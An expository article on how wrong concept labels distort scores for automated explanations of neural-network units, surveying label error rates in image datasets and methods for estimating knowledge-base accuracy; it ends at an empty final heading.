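# How wrong labels affect automated explanations of neural networks

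## How automated explanations depend on labeled data

Automated interpretability uses software to describe in words what the components of a neural network respond to. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple calculations, and the intermediate results are its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations are lists of raw numbers that people cannot interpret. A description such as "crosswalk" or "days of the week" makes one of those numbers understandable. Researchers arrive at the description by comparing the number's value for each input with a label recording what that input contains, and the label may be wrong.

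### Units and their descriptions

A unit is any part of a network that outputs a single number for each input. The simplest example is a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also counts a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a layer's activations with a few active features out of many. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. In the most famous case, which *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) revisits, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Few current tools work with neurons, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), although both it and Cammarata's paper argue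 for going back to them. Labels are used in the same way whichever unit one picks.

Researchers describe units partly for safety. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) starts from the concern that a model's outputs alone may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. Researchers automate the descriptions because there are too many units for people to interpret by hand. OpenAI's project covered 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the features of sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of them.

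A wrong description of a neuron can cause harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chest X-ray model that seems to predict pneumonia because of a "lung opacity" neuron, when the neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. Clinicians who trusted the description could choose the wrong treatment.

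### Proposing an explanation and testing it

The work has two stages. In the proposing stage, a researcher or a program looks for a phrase that fits the unit. Yan and colleagues write this as a search over a set C of candidate concepts:

ĉ = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the unit's activation, c is the concept label, D is the probing dataset (the inputs on which f and c are compared), and sim is a measure of how well they match. Other methods prompt a language model to write a short description of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, instead of choosing from a fixed set of candidates.

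In the testing stage, the phrase is used to predict when the unit fires. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the example "years between 2000 and 2003". If that explanation is right, the neuron should fire on "2001" and not on "pizza", and a failure of either kind counts against it. The test inputs should differ from those that suggested the phrase, since otherwise a description that fits only the original examples will look better than it is.

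*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name, which compares the image regions where a unit is most active with human annotations of those regions and names the unit after the best match. In explain-and-simulate scoring, the method used in OpenAI's project, one language model writes a description and another predicts the activations from the description alone. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applied concept induction to hidden neurons. Concept induction searches for a logical class description that covers the inputs that activate a neuron and excludes those that do not. The search uses a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and class relations such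 as "every skyscraper is a building".

Recent studies still use the two stages. In *C2R* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, one language model described each feature from 15 text samples, and another predicted whether the feature would activate on 15 unseen samples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran experiments on neurons before describing them. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text.

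### Two lists and a score

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all published evaluations reduce to the same calculation, even though these methods look quite different. The score is a function of two lists covering every input in the probing dataset: the unit's activations, which measure how strongly it fired, and the concept labels, which mark whether the concept is present. In explain-and-simulate scoring, the simulator's predictions replace the concept labels.

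Many scores need a yes or no in both lists, so researchers apply a threshold that turns each activation into a yes or no, called an activation label. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as active on the top 0.5% of its activations across the dataset, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero.

Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 images, and that for now every label is correct. Of these images, 100 contain a crosswalk, a prevalence of 1%. A neuron fires on 100 images, and 80 of those show a crosswalk.

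| | Crosswalk | No crosswalk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Neuron silent | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how good an explanation "crosswalk" is. In the table, its accuracy is 99.6%, but a description that never applied would get 99%. The usual scores give less weight, or none at all, to the thousands of images with no crosswalk and no activation.

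- P(concept | active) is the share of activating inputs that show the concept: 80/100 = 0.80.
- P(active | concept) is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit: 80/100 = 0.80.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that are both active and labeled, divided by the number that are either: 80/(80 + 20 + 20) = 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares, or twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two groups: 160/200 = 0.80.
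- The correlation score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. For yes-or-no lists it comes to (80 × 9,880 − 20 × 20)/(100 × 9,900) = 0.80.

IoU and F1 always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU). Correlation can also use the strength of each activation, which thresholding discards.

Neither P(concept | active) nor P(active | concept) is enough on its own to identify what a neuron detects. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on the two dogs and the cat in a set of six animal pictures. "Animal" has a P(concept | active) of 1, since everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but its P(active | concept) is only 0.5. "Dog" has a P(active | concept) of 1 but misses the cat. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

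These shares have no standard names. Huang and colleagues, and later Oikarinen and colleagues, treat the activation as the truth and the explanation as the prediction, so they call P(concept | active) recall and P(active | concept) precision. Yan and colleagues, from the same group as Oikarinen, swap the two names. The choice is arbitrary, but the difference can easily confuse readers. When Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations, 64% of the test inputs that fitted a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the activating inputs fitted the description (recall).

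All 300 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The results are compatible because OpenAI computed that score on only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. A sample this small will rarely include an input that fits the description but does not activate the neuron.

### Where concept labels come from

Concept labels are much more expensive to get than activations. A single pass through the network gives the activations, but someone or something has to judge every input to produce the labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labeling a full dataset for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600, with three crowd workers per image. Researchers have therefore tried several sources of labels.

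Annotated datasets are the oldest source of labels. Network Dissection uses Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues merged from five existing image datasets, with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colors. They warned that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set", and their human evaluation supports this. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's descriptions in the last convolutional layer tested but only 37% in the first, where Broden's colors and textures seldom matched what the units detected. Raters accepted 82% of human-written descriptions in that first layer, so most of these units could be described.

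Crowd workers can judge concepts that no dataset covers, at the price given above, but their judgments are fairly noisy. Language models and vision-language models (which relate images to text) are cheaper. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether the strings that activated a neuron matched the neuron's description, then checked the resulting test sentences by hand.

An automated method can also generate its inputs and use the prompts as labels. In MAIA, a system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes some image prompts that should activate a unit and others that should not, and the test compares the unit's responses to the two sets of images. An image made from the prompt "a crosswalk at night" then counts as a crosswalk image. This approach needs a generator that can draw the concept. That requirement limits *LINE* (2026), a method that labels vision neurons with language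 and text-to-image models, in medical and satellite imaging.

Knowledge bases add labels to the ones annotators wrote. Dalal and colleagues used ADE20K, a collection of scenes with the objects in each image listed by name. They matched each name by exact spelling to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. An image labeled "door" is therefore assigned to the class "door" and every class above it, so a mistake in the hierarchy can affect all the images below it.

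### Omissions, false labels and their link to activation

Errors in concept labels are either omissions, where a concept is present but not labeled, or false labels, where a concept is labeled but not present. The source of the labels affects how common each error is. Oikarinen and colleagues note that labels from prompts are prone to omissions, because the comparison images often come from an ordinary dataset and some of them contain the concept. For example, a street photograph in the comparison set may well show a crosswalk but not be labeled "crosswalk" because it wasn't generated from that prompt.

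Sometimes the vocabulary lacks a concept entirely, so the concept goes unlabeled in every image that shows it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron that appeared to detect shops or shop windows. ADE20K has no label for either, and two explanation methods returned related concepts such as "trader name". The remedy was to add the missing concepts, label them in the images with a segmentation model, and rerun the search.

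The effect of label errors also depends on whether they are related to the unit's activation. Independent label error does not depend on the activation once the true content of the input is fixed. For example, an annotator might miss one crosswalk in five, whether or not the neuron fires on it. Activation-dependent label error is more common on inputs where the unit fires, or on inputs where it does not. Suppose annotators tend to miss worn crosswalks with hardly any paint left, and the neuron tends not to fire on them either. The missing labels are then concentrated among images where the neuron is silent, which removes evidence against the explanation that the neuron detects crosswalks. This may be particularly likely when the labeler is itself a neural network, since it may fail on the same images as the network under study.

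### A wrong explanation and a wrong label can look the same

Bau and colleagues found a unit that their method named "crosswalk" and a human annotator named "horizontal lines". Suppose the neuron in the table also responds to horizontal lines. It fires on 80 crosswalks with clear stripes and on 20 pictures of blinds and staircases, and it misses 20 crosswalks with faded paint, so its IoU with "crosswalk" is 0.67. The labels are right, but the explanation "crosswalk" is wrong, or at best incomplete.

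A different neuron might fire on all 100 crosswalks and on nothing else. The explanation "crosswalk" is then exactly right, and its IoU would be 1 if the labels were correct. But suppose the annotators overlooked 20 of the crosswalks and put the label on 20 images without one. There are again 100 active images, 100 labeled images and 80 in both groups, so the IoU is again 0.67. Annotators don't have to be very careless to lower the score this much. In this example, they missed one crosswalk in five and wrongly labeled only 0.2% of the other images.

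No other choice of score would help, because every score is computed from the two lists and the lists are identical. The images fall into eight groups, depending on whether the concept is present, whether the label says it is, and whether the unit fires. The lists give only four counts, each the sum of two groups, and many different divisions of the dataset produce the same four counts. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, which means that no amount of such data would determine the quantity of interest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research should treat explanations as statistical estimates and address identifiability explicitly, since existing methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

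Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the lists. For one neuron, a person could look at the 40 images on which the lists disagree. That is much harder for thousands of units, and automatic diagnosis does not yet seem to be a substitute. *DECODE* (2026), a study of why automated explanations fail, tested a baseline that sorted 16,384 features into five diagnostic categories. The baseline identified only 10% of the features whose correct diagnosis was "noisy activation" and classed 58% of them as well explained. The reference answers covered only 233 features and included a disproportionate number of difficult ones, so the baseline probably does better on ordinary features.

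## How often concept labels are wrong

A mediocre score is easier to interpret if you know roughly how often the labels used to compute it are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the first systematic estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which covers ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The text rates were 1.09% for newsgroup posts, 2.90% for film reviews and 3.90% for Amazon reviews.

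An algorithm compared each label with a trained classifier's predictions and flagged the suspicious ones. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example (or at a sample of them, in the largest datasets), and a label counted as an error if fewer than three workers thought it fit the example. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.83% of the validation set. Nobody checked the other 44,560 images, so 5.83% is a lower bound.

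### One label per photograph

People have since relabeled all 50,000 images and found about twice as many errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to box every object that stands out at first sight, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the same annotations but excluded images with uncertain answers, and found that 11.1% of labels were wrong. With a 2020 relabeling, in which raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, the figure was 15.7%.

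The two relabelings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, about the same as the error rate itself. So the original label is wrong according to both in only about 6% of images, and according to at least one in about 20%. The error rate is therefore quite uncertain even for this heavily studied dataset.

A wrong class name usually causes two errors. If a photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier", the "pier" class gains a false label and the "suspension bridge" class is missing a correct one. Some images show no ImageNet class, so any class label is false. Volkov and colleagues put the share of such images at 3.8%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covered 625 of the classes, put it at about 5%.

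ImageNet allows only one label per image, so even a correct label can leave out other classes that are present. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a cell phone and four other ImageNet classes. A researcher who treats every unlabeled class as absent makes seven mistakes on this image. Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in 33.3% of images. Some of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues counted were also omissions. In 597 of the 2,916 images, most workers saw both the given class and the one the algorithm suggested.

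Earlier audits found several classes in only 11.0% to 21.6% of images. The difference seems to come largely from how thoroughly the annotators searched. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but stopped when the annotators began marking objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognize only from context. An omission rate therefore means little without a rule for which objects count as present.

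### Missing objects in detailed annotations

Omissions are the main error even in datasets that outline many objects in each image. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated two collections of everyday scenes (COCO and Pascal VOC) and two of street scenes (KITTI and Cityscapes). Some workers marked every possible object with a point, others drew a box around it, and at least 11 people then chose its class. In COCO's 5,000 validation images, they found 16,219 missing boxes, equal to 44.1% of the original number, but only 254 boxes (0.7%) with the wrong class. Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning*, similarly found that outlines around nothing visible were rare.

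When experts reviewed 600 random images, they found that COCO's original annotations missed 13.1% of the visible objects, compared with 11.1% for Cityscapes and 18.6% for Pascal VOC. The 44.1% figure for COCO is relative to the number of original boxes, and it includes many tiny objects and members of groups that COCO had not boxed individually. It is therefore not the chance that COCO misses an object. Counting only confident cases at least 40 pixels tall leaves 2,685 missing boxes, or 7.3%.

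Which of these rates matters depends on whether the explanation is scored on whole images or on image regions. A whole image wrongly lacks the label "car" only if the annotators missed every car in it, so a street photograph with nine of its ten cars outlined is still labeled correctly. When regions are scored, as in Network Dissection, the tenth car counts as an error. Rates per object therefore overstate the errors in whole-image labels, perhaps by a lot for common objects.

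A single expert annotator labeled ADE20K, the scene dataset that Dalal and colleagues used for concept induction, and could add new names at any time. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, asked this annotator to label 61 images again six months later. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. Different names, such as "truck" for "car", accounted for 6.0% of pixels, objects missing from one version for 5.9%, and differently drawn boundaries for 5.7%. A few images dominated these averages, and the median share of pixels with different names was 0.3%.

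This test measures consistency, so an object overlooked both times counts as a match. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trained a network on deliberately damaged labels and had people check the errors it suggested. In 200 random validation images, they confirmed at least 21 errors for ADE20K and 35 for COCO. The search probably missed many errors in COCO, because at the rate Penquitt and colleagues measured, 200 images would have about 650 missing boxes, or 107 under the stricter count. The true number for ADE20K is probably well above 21 too. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) judged ADE20K's labels too incomplete for testing neurons and had crowd workers add missing ones to 1,050 images.

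### Attributes and merged vocabularies

CUB is a set of 11,788 bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), each image's labels came from a single crowd worker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might call a belly "red" while another might call it "rufous". The paper therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every image of the species the same attributes.

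The vote removes some errors and adds others. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels match the per-image labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement was just 84% where the worker had been certain, so unsure workers are not the main cause. Often the attribute is typical of the species but hidden in the photograph, which makes the species-level label wrong for that image. In other cases, the bird has a less common plumage, and the vote overrides the worker's correct label. The workers also made mistakes, such as marking tail attributes in a picture of a head. The 18% disagreement is therefore not the error rate of either set of labels. About 4% of the species names are also wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), and a bird with the wrong name receives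 another species' attributes.

Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection, had the added difficulty of combining several vocabularies. Its builders merged labels that shared synonyms and ignored distinctions such as left and right, which gave 1,197 classes, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). *Hide and Seek* (2026) examines a later version made of image crops, in which a vision-language model had trouble telling positive from negative examples of some concepts. The researchers inspected the images and found wrong labels for 27 of 170 concepts, including "eye", "clock" and "faucet". This figure doesn't apply to the original Broden, because cropping may have introduced some of the errors, and it counts concepts rather than mislabeled images.

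### Crowd workers can agree and still be wrong

Researchers often report how well raters agree, since they can measure this without knowing the correct labels. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the raters make different mistakes. Suppose three raters each misjudge 20% of images. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10% of images. If all their mistakes come from one shared misconception, they agree on every image and the vote is wrong on 20%.

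Labelers often share a misconception when a concept takes expertise to recognize. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes would have helped little, and they cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for such fine distinctions. Northcutt and colleagues also found that all five workers occasionally agreed on a wrong correction.

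*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) measured how consistently people label faces and, separately, how accurate a dataset's face labels are. Two annotators independently judged 40 attributes in 1,000 images to measure consistency. A manual audit then estimated how many of the dataset's own values were correct.

The wording of the question can also lead raters to the same mistake. Penquitt and colleagues compared answers with and without a proposed class. Raters tended to accept the proposed class for Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but showed little of this tendency for KITTI. Evaluations of neuron explanations are exposed to this bias because raters usually judge whether an image shows a named concept. In their crowd study of neuron explanations, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimated the workers' error rate at about 13%.

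### Language and vision-language models as labelers

Model-made labels matter most for sparse autoencoders. In the survey by Oikarinen and colleagues, both studies of sparse-autoencoder features took their labels from a language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how accurately models perform a related task, judging whether a text meets a stated criterion. On chemistry answers and chatbot replies about health, three inexpensive language models matched the human verdict in 70% to 80% of yes-or-no cases. Recognizing "days of the week" in a passage is surely easier, but many feature descriptions are subtler than that.

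Sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated from accuracy alone, and for rare concepts, specificity mostly determines how many labels are false. In the example with 10,000 images, a labeler with 95% specificity would wrongly label 495 images "crosswalk", about five times the number that contain one.

Vision-language models can also accept many false labels. Guo had two of them look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier had misclassified. A human annotator judged 10% of the labels wrong, but the models judged only 4.0% wrong, so they missed most of the errors. This test is difficult because the wrong labels are often plausible. A labeler would probably reject a randomly chosen concept more reliably.

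Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone outperforms crowd annotators who lack training or expertise, even though GPT-5.4 named a class that was present in only 77.6% of ImageNet images. In an earlier study of difficult images, their trained annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases where the two disagreed. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* notes that showing annotators a list of model predictions also prevented many omissions.

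Models share many errors, so a second model is a weaker check than it may seem. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. The language models in their study had given the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The vendors' larger models also repeated the mistakes. Some of this overlap may come from wrong human labels, because when a human label is wrong, models that agree on the correct verdict are counted as sharing an error.

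For images, Volkov and colleagues combined GPT-5.4 with SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model, because earlier work had found that the two models' errors were uncorrelated. When the models agreed on an ImageNet class, they were still wrong 4.74% of the time.

### Prompts as labels for generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation as a prompt for an image generator, then compares the neuron's response to the generated images with its response to control photographs. The paper checks this method on output-layer neurons, whose correct class is known. In four networks, the average chance that a generated image activated the neuron more strongly than a control image was 98% to 99% when the prompt was the correct class and 44% to 49% when it was a random class. The generated images therefore usually show the prompted concept, at least for ImageNet classes, so few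 of them should be mislabeled.

A high score on this check cannot rule out omissions. A generated picture of a crosswalk will usually include a road, and perhaps cars and street lights, none of which the prompt mentions. A neuron that detects street lights could respond to many of these images and make "crosswalk" look like a good explanation. Omissions are also hard to remove from the control photographs. For ImageNet, excluding every image labeled with the target class is not enough, because a third of the images show classes beyond the one on the label.

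### Errors that depend on the unit's activation

Shared errors are most dangerous when one language model writes the explanation and a similar one supplies the labels. If both models misinterpret the same passages, the false labels fall on the passages that activate the feature, so a wrong description looks right. Rao and Callison-Burch measured shared errors that make this plausible, although they studied judges of written answers, not feature descriptions.

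Human labels can have the same problem if the network learned from them. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers reproduced ImageNet's systematic label errors more than smaller classifiers did. A unit in such a network may fire on exactly the images that annotators mislabeled. On CUB, a unit that recognizes a species from its head will agree with the species-level label for tail color even when the tail is not visible. Saralajew and colleagues found that models trained on those labels used the head to predict body, wing and tail attributes.

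Omissions probably depend on activation too, since the objects that annotators miss are often small, and a unit may respond weakly to small objects. The choice of which single object to label in an ImageNet photograph has less to do with the unit. According to Volkov and colleagues, that choice usually follows from the search query used to find the picture.

Guo found that 61% of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Label errors would be concentrated in those images even if they were independent of activation, because an accurate classifier's prediction differs from the label mainly when the label is wrong. The result shows where label errors are easiest to find, but not whether they depend on activation.

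| Source of labels | Typical error | Measured rate | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the given label | False label, usually with an omission | At least 5.8% of images | Algorithm flags, then five crowd workers (Northcutt and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, the given label | False label, usually with an omission | About 12% of images | Full re-annotation (Volkov and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, classes without a label | Omission | 33.3% of images show more than one class | Full re-annotation (Volkov and colleagues) |
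| COCO | Missing object | 13.1% of visible objects | Expert review of 600 images (Penquitt and colleagues) |
| ADE20K | Missing object, inconsistent name or boundary | 17.6% of pixels changed | Same annotator, six months later (Zhou and colleagues) |
| CUB attributes, by species | Attribute labeled but not visible | About 18% of pairs disagree | Comparison with per-image labels (Saralajew and colleagues) |
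| Broden, cropped version | Unreliable concept | 27 of 170 concepts | Inspection of concepts a model failed on (*Hide and Seek*) |
| Language models, yes-or-no text criteria | Wrong verdict, often shared | 20% to 30% of verdicts | Comparison with human verdicts (Rao and Callison-Burch) |
| Vision-language models, ImageNet-A labels | Accepting a wrong name | 4.0% of labels judged wrong, against 10% by a person | Comparison with one annotator's blind labels (Guo) |
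| Generated images | Content the prompt did not mention | Not covered by the check on known classes | Response of output neurons (Kopf and colleagues) |

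## How often knowledge bases are wrong, and how that is estimated

Concept induction introduces another source of wrong labels because it expands each image's annotations with whatever a knowledge base implies about them. Large knowledge bases like Wikidata, DBpedia, YAGO and NELL usually store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, graduated from, University of North Carolina). Many also contain class relations, which matter most for labeling neurons.

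A researcher who labels images this way can run into four kinds of fault:

- A false fact is a stored statement about an individual thing that isn't true, such as a wrong birthplace. If the individual thing is an image, a false fact about its contents is a false label.
- A missing fact is a true statement that the knowledge base lacks. For an image, this is an omission.
- A false class relation places one class under another where it does not belong, as in "every bridge is a building".
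- A wrong match connects a word in the dataset to the wrong class, for example the "crane" on a building site to the bird.

Knowledge bases usually follow the open-world assumption, which treats an absent statement as unknown rather than false. If a knowledge base lists one child for a person, the person may still have a second. Similarly, an image with no "crosswalk" annotation may still show a crosswalk, and only an explicit statement could rule that out. But the concept induction program that Dalal and colleagues used, which Sarker and Hitzler (2018) present in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, counts a negative example as excluded whenever the knowledge base does not imply that the description applies to it. An unannotated crosswalk therefore has the same effect as no crosswalk.

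Most published accuracy figures count only false facts. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) define accuracy as the share of stored facts that are correct, and explicitly leave out class relations. Missing facts cannot affect such a figure either, because people check only stored facts to estimate it.

### Checking a random sample

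Nobody can check hundreds of millions of facts by hand, so researchers estimate accuracy from a sample. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. An auditor draws a small batch of facts at random and asks people to judge whether each one is correct, if possible against several sources. The auditor then computes the share of correct facts and its margin of error, and draws another batch if the margin is still too wide.

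For independently sampled facts, the number needed is roughly

n = p(1 − p)z²/ε²

Here p is the accuracy, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating an accuracy of 95% to within 3 percentage points takes 0.95 × 0.05 × 1.96²/0.03² = 202.8, or 203 facts. With the same margin, it would take 1,068 facts if the accuracy were 50% and 43 if it were 99%. The auditor doesn't know p beforehand, so the procedure works in batches.

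The size of the knowledge base does not appear in the formula, and in practice it hardly affects how many facts an audit needs to check. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, simulated audits with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. They had to check 116 facts on average for a collection of 1,860 facts, and 131 for an artificial collection of 101 million. Both collections were about 90% accurate.

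The margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. It assumes that the people who judge the facts are right, which is a strong assumption when the knowledge base is very accurate. Suppose 99% of the facts are true and the judges give the wrong verdict on 1% of facts, whether true or false. The estimated accuracy would then be about 98%, which doubles the apparent error rate, and a larger sample would not correct this.

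### When nearly every checked fact is correct

The sample-size formula comes from the simplest confidence interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the share of correct facts in the sample. This interval fails when p̂ is close to 100%. If the first 30 facts all turn out to be correct, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The procedure stops there, apparently certain that the knowledge base contains no errors.

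*Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) reports that 7% of 1,000 simulated audits found no errors in a NELL sample whose accuracy was 91%. This happens much more often at higher accuracy. At 99%, a random batch of 30 facts contains no errors 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). In Marchesin and Silvello's 2024 paper, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value in 82% of audits of the NELL sample, but in only 20% of audits of a YAGO sample with 99% accuracy. Error-free batches probably account for most of the shortfall on YAGO.

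The Wilson interval avoids the problem. For each possible true accuracy, it takes the sampling error that this accuracy would produce, and keeps the accuracy if the observed sample would not be too surprising. A sample of 30 correct facts out of 30 is unsurprising at 95% accuracy but would be unusual at 80%. The resulting formula is

(p̂ + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n) ± z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

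For 30 correct facts out of 30, the Wilson interval is 88.7% to 100%. Half the width of that interval is 5.7 points, so an auditor who wants a margin of 5 points has to check more facts. In the 2024 simulations, Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for both samples, but they required checking more facts, an average of 116 for NELL instead of 107.

*A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) notes that the Wilson interval leans toward 50% in small samples. This effect shrinks as the sample grows. If 193 of 203 facts are correct, the Wald interval is 92.1% to 98.1% and the Wilson interval is 91.2% to 97.3%. The choice of interval therefore matters mainly for audits that might stop early.

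Both are confidence intervals, so the 95% describes how often the method would capture the true accuracy over many repeated audits, not the probability that one audit's interval contains it. A Bayesian credible interval has a more natural interpretation, which is that the accuracy lies inside it with 95% probability, given the sample and a prior. The prior is a distribution that describes belief about the accuracy before any facts are checked. If every accuracy is equally likely at first, then after c correct and w incorrect facts the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + w). The auditor reports the shortest range that holds 95% of this distribution.

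For 30 correct facts out of 30, the shortest 95% range is 90.8% to 100%. A common alternative cuts 2.5% from each end of the distribution and gives 88.8% to 99.9%, which is wider and excludes 100%, the value that fits the data best. The shortest range narrows sooner, so the audit can stop earlier. Marchesin and Silvello report up to 47% lower annotation costs in audits that demand high precision. Their algorithm computes intervals from several priors at once and accepts the first that is narrow enough to meet the target. Choosing a prior by its result makes the 95% somewhat approximate, though reasonable priors give similar intervals once the sample is large.

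### Making the checks cheaper

Much of an annotator's time goes into working out what a fact is about. "Michael Jordan" could be the basketball player or the computer scientist, and the annotator has to work out which before checking where he was born. Gao and colleagues estimated that identifying the subject takes about 45 seconds and checking each fact takes another 25. Cluster sampling, which means checking several facts about the same subject, therefore saves time. On a knowledge base of films and television, checking 174 facts about 174 subjects took 3.53 hours, while checking 178 facts about 24 subjects took 1.4 hours.

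The version they recommend has two stages. The auditor picks subjects with probability proportional to the number of facts about each, then checks at most a few randomly chosen facts per subject. The plain average of the sampled subjects' accuracies is an unbiased estimate of the whole knowledge base's accuracy.

Facts about one subject tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra fact adds less information than an independent one. The required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts per subject and ρ is the correlation between them. With three facts per subject and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, so an auditor needs about 285 facts instead of 203. At the times above, checking them takes 3.2 hours, compared with 3.9 hours for 203 facts about separate subjects. An auditor who ignores the factor will check too few facts and get an interval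 that is too narrow.

Stratified sampling divides the knowledge base into groups that are likely to differ in accuracy, samples every group, and weights the results by group size. It helps only if the groups do differ in accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggested grouping subjects by their number of facts, because subjects with many facts seemed more accurate. Marchesin and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction on the same NELL sample, and grouping by size saved little.

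They had more success when they had four language models judge every fact and grouped subjects by the average vote. People then needed to check only 54 NELL facts on average, compared with 116 for cluster sampling alone. For DBpedia, the average fell only from 224 to 195. Perfect grouping would have reduced it to 46, so the votes were a poor guide to which DBpedia facts were wrong. Poor votes cannot bias the estimate in this design, because people still judge every sampled fact.

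The older method *KGEval* (2016) was riskier because it inferred whether some facts were correct from crowd workers' judgments of others. A mistake could therefore spread to related facts, and it is hard to say how much bias this caused. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on YAGO, KGEval also needed 204 human judgments and 18 hours of computing, while cluster sampling needed about 32 judgments and less than a second.

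### Language models as fact checkers

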